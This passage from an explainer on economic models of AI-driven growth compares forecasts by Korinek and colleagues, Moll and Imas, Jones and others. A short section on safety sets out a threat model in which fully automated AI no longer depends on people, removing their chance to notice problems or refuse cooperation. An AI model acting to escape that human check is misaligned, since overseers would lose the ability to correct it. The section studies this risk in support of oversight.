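With a capital share of 95%, partly automating research would be enough, since capital would need to account for only about 15% of research inputs. If machines replace people in production and no resource is fixed, any positive capital share of research inputs is enough. If limits to parallel research hold technology to a constant growth rate, output would still grow double-exponentially, as it does when AI automates production alone.

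A similar feedback loop has occurred before, with people in place of machines. While population rose in step with output, more people produced more ideas, which increased the food supply and allowed the population to grow further. According to Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), the world's population took 1,100 years to double from about 200 million in the year 0, and 60 years to double from 1.6 billion in 1900. Michael Kremer used a model with this feedback loop to explain the acceleration.

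The table above treats natural resources as a Cobb-Douglas input with a constant 5% share. If they are a gross complement instead, long-run growth depends on technology that makes the resources more productive, and the test is again how lambda compares with beta. If lambda is one third of beta, growth eventually slows even though machines do all production and all research. Growth would first accelerate for a long time, because the slowdown begins only when resources earn one third of income.

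### A network of research sectors

A single research equation cannot show what happens when AI automates software research but little else. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, including Korinek, 2026) replaces it with a semi-endogenous model of several research sectors. The model has two feedback loops. Research and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive, and higher output funds more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

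A simplified case with two sectors shows how the loops combine. Twice as efficient software on twice as efficient chips can run four times as many virtual researchers. If people and machines combine in Cobb-Douglas form in both kinds of research, progress accelerates when

(automated share of software research × software ratio) + (automated share of chip research × chip ratio) > 1

where each ratio is lambda/beta in that sector. Suppose the software ratio is 0.9. Fully automated software research then falls just short. If the chip ratio is 4, automating 5% of chip research adds 0.2, and the total rises to 1.1. Higher output, by paying for more chips, would add a little more. With a software ratio of 0.5, however, the same 5% brings the total only to 0.7.

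Forethought adds up the ratios for sectors that AI has fully automated in the same way. It gives rough probabilities that AI progress would accelerate: 50% for software alone, 75% for software and chip design together, and 90% if robots also build the chips. These estimates leave out regulation and other human obstacles, and concern AI capabilities, not economic output.

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, full automation of software research, with only 5% automation in the other sectors, produces a singularity within six years.

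This result depends heavily on the returns to software research. If growing computing power accounts for much of past software progress, a calibration to past trends overstates what additional virtual researchers could achieve. The simulation also starts from fully automated software research, so the six years are counted from that point rather than from today.

The 5% figure depends on how machines and people combine in the other sectors. In the Cobb-Douglas case, a small automated share always helps, but if tasks are gross complements, the human 95% would eventually hold back the rest. Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite such bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, so the result also depends on an assumption about the speed of automation. A semi-endogenous model also has no ceiling on parallel research. With a ceiling like the one in the survey,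 software research would stop accelerating however many virtual researchers the chips could run.

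## How to test a growth forecast against the framework

The framework's five questions lead to a long-run outcome but don't say when it will arrive. Anyone who forecasts growth for a particular year also has to say how fast the economy will move towards that outcome. Two pieces published in September 2026 show how much a forecast depends on this speed.

### Two views of the coming years

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas call annual growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, although they say an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun. In one of the scenarios by Korinek and colleagues for the Anthropic Institute, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Growth then reaches 15% a year, and the labour share falls from 60% to 45%. Korinek and Jones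 did this work for Anthropic, which sells AI and so has a stake in how people judge its effects, but they write that the views are their own.

Neither piece is strictly a forecast. Moll and Imas explain which assumptions double-digit growth requires and why they doubt them, while Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. Growth in their middle scenario is 5.4%, close to Moll and Imas's baseline, though it reaches that rate within four years. The two pieces differ mainly on whether the extreme scenario should be taken seriously.

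Moll and Imas have bet that American output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. Growth of 12% would contradict their argument, but they would still win the bet. They would narrowly lose if the economy followed the extreme scenario and then kept growing at its 2030 rate.

Korinek and colleagues choose the values in the first six rows below, and their model produces the last three.

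| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
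| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |

The extreme scenario's values for reach, adoption and productivity are each about one and a half to two times those of the substantial scenario, and the differences compound because the values are multiplied together. In mid-2026, by the same measures, AI could affect 14% of work and people used it for a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. In the extreme scenario, that share reaches 30% by the start of 2030, a 21-fold increase in three and a half years. The substantial scenario requires a ninefold increase and the modest one a threefold increase. Someone who finds 15% growth absurd should be able to say which of the three inputs is too high.

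### Where the assumptions differ

On the framework's question about sectors, the extreme scenario covers only the cognitive part of producing goods and services. Korinek and colleagues leave out advances in robotics, which is the main reason they stop at 2030. Cognitive occupations employ 62% of American workers, so AI would eventually run out of cognitive work to take over. The 15% rate therefore applies only during a transition, and nothing in the scenario would sustain it afterwards.

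Research contributes almost nothing to the forecast growth. By 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6% higher than it would have been without AI, because extra research takes decades to accumulate and, in the model, better research doesn't lead to more automation. Korinek and colleagues say their estimate of this effect is probably a lower bound.

This matters for Moll and Imas, who list five assumptions and argue that double-digit growth requires all of them:

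- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much economic value.
- Technology grows explosively because AI automates research.

The extreme scenario reaches 15% growth without automated research, so it doesn't seem necessary for a few years of very fast growth. The scenario isn't a clean test of this, though, because Korinek and colleagues assume the productivity gain from AI, and they acknowledge that this gain already includes whatever AI contributes to its own improvement.

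Capital has a larger effect than research. Korinek and colleagues base the supply of capital on earlier work by Moll and two co-authors, but halve its response to higher returns because five years is a short time to build more. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is still 56% larger than without AI, and GDP is 32% higher. GDP would be 21% higher if capital responded only a third as strongly as they assume, and 43% higher if investors supplied any amount at the usual return.

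### Weak links and the speed of automation

Charles Jones's weak-link argument supports Moll and Imas's doubts about speed. When tasks are gross complements, the ones that machines can't do limit total output. A company that gets its software for free still needs drivers and warehouses, and it can't sell much more until those improve too.

Jones made the argument in the Summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. In one of his illustrative calculations, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), AI replaces all cognitive labour, which he takes to be half of economic inputs, and GDP rises by only 19% over a few decades.

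The production function shows how strong the complementarity must be for such a small gain. Suppose AI makes half of all tasks free and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by 2^(−1/rho), which is 1.19 if rho is −4 (an elasticity of 0.2) but 2 if rho is −1 (an elasticity of 0.5). If the workers and equipment released from the automated half could move to the other half and be just as productive there, the multiples would be 2.4 and 4.

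Estimates of the elasticity between tasks vary widely. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 and note that Jones and Christopher Tonetti assume a lower value in their 2026 paper on weak links. The essay *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* calls Jones and Tonetti's paper a reasonable way to measure how much of past growth came from automation. Its author doubts that the paper will change optimists' minds and notes that nothing in the model is specific to AI.

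Jones also co-authored the extreme scenario, in which AI does only half of cognitive work but raises GDP by 32% within four years. The gap is smaller than it looks because productivity in that scenario rises by 13%, and most of the rest of the GDP increase comes from the larger capital stock.

How long a gain takes to arrive matters as much as its size. The table shows how much a one-off rise in output adds to annual growth, on top of the roughly 2% that would have occurred anyway.

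| Total rise in output | Over 20 years | Over 10 years | Over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Twofold | 3.5% | 7.2% | 14.9% |
| Fourfold | 7.2% | 14.9% | 32.0% |

Moll and Imas recommend that anyone making a forecast first ask how much richer people will be in 15 years and then work out the growth rate. For people to be twice as rich by then, growth must average 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make them ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30, which most people would hesitate to predict if asked directly.

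The reply to the weak-link argument is that automation need not stop at half. As Davidson and colleagues found for research, bottlenecks matter less if AI keeps removing them quickly. In the task model, when capital is abundant and displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, output per worker grows at

share of remaining tasks automated each year × (1 − rho)/(−rho)

The multiplier is 2 when rho is −1 and 1.25 when rho is −4, so 10% growth requires AI to take over 5% of the remaining tasks a year in the first case and 8% in the second. The required rate rises as tasks become harder to substitute for each other, but even if they could not be substituted at all, it would be 10%, twice the rate needed when rho is −1.

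In the simulation by Aghion and colleagues that reproduced normal growth, automation took over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year. Between mid-2026 and 2030, AI takes over about 2% a year in the substantial scenario and about 9% in the extreme scenario. The two views differ mainly on whether AI can automate work at several times the historical pace for years.

Models cannot settle whether a growth forecast is right. In Epoch AI's GATE model, growth passes 30% a year once AI has automated roughly 50–70% of tasks, according to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*. The model's default rho is −0.65, and even much stronger bottlenecks usually fail to prevent a massive acceleration in the first five simulated years. But Epoch AI considers that pace far too aggressive to be plausible.

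History supports the slower view. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of power in the American economy until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* AI has spread faster than that. In all three of their scenarios, Korinek and colleagues assume lower adoption than the recent uptake of language models would suggest, partly because earlier technologies took so long to spread. Electricity's slow spread is a reason for caution about the extreme scenario, but firms can start using software without rebuilding their factories.

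### Regulation, scarce inputs and demand

Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 review, *Explosive growth from AI automation*, covers nine objections to fast growth. They call growth explosive only when world output rises by more than 30% in a year, a much higher threshold than Moll and Imas's. By that definition, even the extreme scenario is not explosive.

They take regulation seriously, since governments could restrict both the development and the use of AI. But to prevent explosive growth, the restrictions would generally have to last and cover many countries and companies, despite strong incentives to use AI and the falling cost of training it. This is a stronger reason to doubt that regulation would prevent explosive growth permanently than to doubt that it would delay it. Slow approval in a few large sectors could substantially reduce growth over Moll and Imas's 10 to 15 years.

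Inputs that take time to build up, such as energy and capital, are another of their main uncertainties. They estimate what fast growth would demand of investment in a model where technology stands still and people can build AI workers. Growth exceeds 30% a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

If AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the computing hardware for one AI worker would cost about $15,000, and a saving rate of 20% would be enough. Western countries have saved that much in the past. If an AI worker cost $30,000, the required saving rate would be about 32%, and at $150,000 people would have to save everything they produced. Delays of a few years in turning investment into AI workers lower the growth rate only slightly.

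The $15,000 covers computing but not a robot body. Much of the economy is physical work, so the cost of robots could determine whether the condition holds.

In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), Diane Coyle objects that the Anthropic scenarios, like most economic studies of AI, concentrate on productivity and neglect what people will want the extra output for. This is a real gap, and Korinek and colleagues concede that their model leaves out the possibility that job losses reduce spending and so cause further job losses. But a shortage of demand more plausibly explains a few bad years than a permanent limit on growth, because owners of capital can invest the income they don't consume in more machines.

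### What the data show so far

William Nordhaus proposed checking the data for signs that should precede a take-off. If capital were becoming a gross substitute for labour, economic growth and capital's share of income should both be rising, and computers and software should make up a rapidly growing share of the capital stock.

Trammell and Korinek report that the tests in Nordhaus's 2021 paper were negative. Growth was not rising, computing's share of capital was not rising sharply, and capital's share of income had increased only modestly, for reasons that probably had little to do with AI. One of the two researchers has since extended the tests to 2025 and reached the same conclusions. The supply chains for robots and computer equipment also show little evidence of machines building machines at an accelerating rate.

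Newer evidence is similar. On 27 November 2026, the economist Justin Wolfers wrote that we are still waiting for AI's productivity boom (Wolfers (2026), in *AI Won't Fix Our Debt*). In September, Korinek and colleagues described AI's effects on the labour market as relatively muted, despite rapid growth in its use. They consider this compatible with both the modest scenario and the early part of the extreme one. Present data can hardly distinguish between the three scenarios, because they coincide in mid-2026 and almost all of the divergence comes after 2027.

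Nordhaus's tests could also miss an acceleration that begins inside AI research. Information-processing equipment accounts for less than 2% of American GDP, and AI laboratories use only part of it. Their researchers could become several times as productive without visibly changing national output, at least until the results reached other industries. If the progress came from better software on existing chips, computing's share of capital would not rise either. Trammell and Korinek conclude that the absence of effects in economic data can't rule out a sudden change, since a take-off led by research would give very little warning.

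Data from the research sector are more useful here. Trammell and Korinek cite work by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues showing that capital's share of the inputs to AI research is growing at an increasing rate. A rising capital share is one of Nordhaus's signs, but this work shows it in only one sector.

### Safety when people are still needed

Trammell and Korinek see a different safety concern in each kind of automation. When AI automates research while production still depends on people, the particular danger is a rapid acceleration that ordinary economic indicators don't show. When AI automates physical production too, it can act on the material world without relying on people. People have some chance to notice a problem or refuse to cooperate while an AI system still needs them to build and run things, and full automation would remove that chance.

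Trammell and Korinek note that both optimists and pessimists use AI's potential to raise growth as a rough measure of its potential to do harm. They find this reasonable, since growth and harm both depend on what the systems can do. But the measure is a poor guide to timing, because in a research-led take-off dangerous capabilities could arrive well before high growth. A forecast of 4–5% growth for the next decade should therefore not by itself reassure anyone about safety.

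### Common errors

People often mistake a long-run result for a prediction of when something will happen. Someone can accept that automating production would eventually lead to double-exponential growth and still agree with Moll and Imas about the next 15 years, since Moll and Imas say explicitly that they are not arguing about 2080 or 2100. Erdil and Besiroglu don't contradict them either, because their even odds of explosive growth cover the whole century.

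When a model implies infinite output, readers can test whether growth could reach a threshold such as 30% a year. At that rate an economy grows nearly 14-fold in a decade, and they can check whether energy, land and materials would allow it. Using a threshold avoids the mistakes of readers who take infinite output as a prediction or dismiss the model because of it.

Another mistake is to assume that today's elasticity of substitution between capital and labour will persist. Forecasters often make this mistake because they confuse that elasticity with the one between tasks, which may stay at 0.5 throughout, as it does in all three Anthropic scenarios. The elasticity between capital and labour depends on which tasks machines can do, and it can rise above one as machines become able to do more tasks.

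The labour share can fall without wages falling. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the labour share drops by a quarter, but the average wage is 9.7% higher than without AI. GDP is about a third larger, so total pay is almost unchanged, and the average rises largely because 12% unemployment leaves fewer workers to share that pay. Wages are 11.5% lower in cognitive occupations and 34% higher in all others. The average wage would be 9% lower than without AI if capital responded only a third as strongly to higher returns, and 30% higher if investors supplied any amount of capital at the usual return. The labour share falls well below 60% in all three cases.
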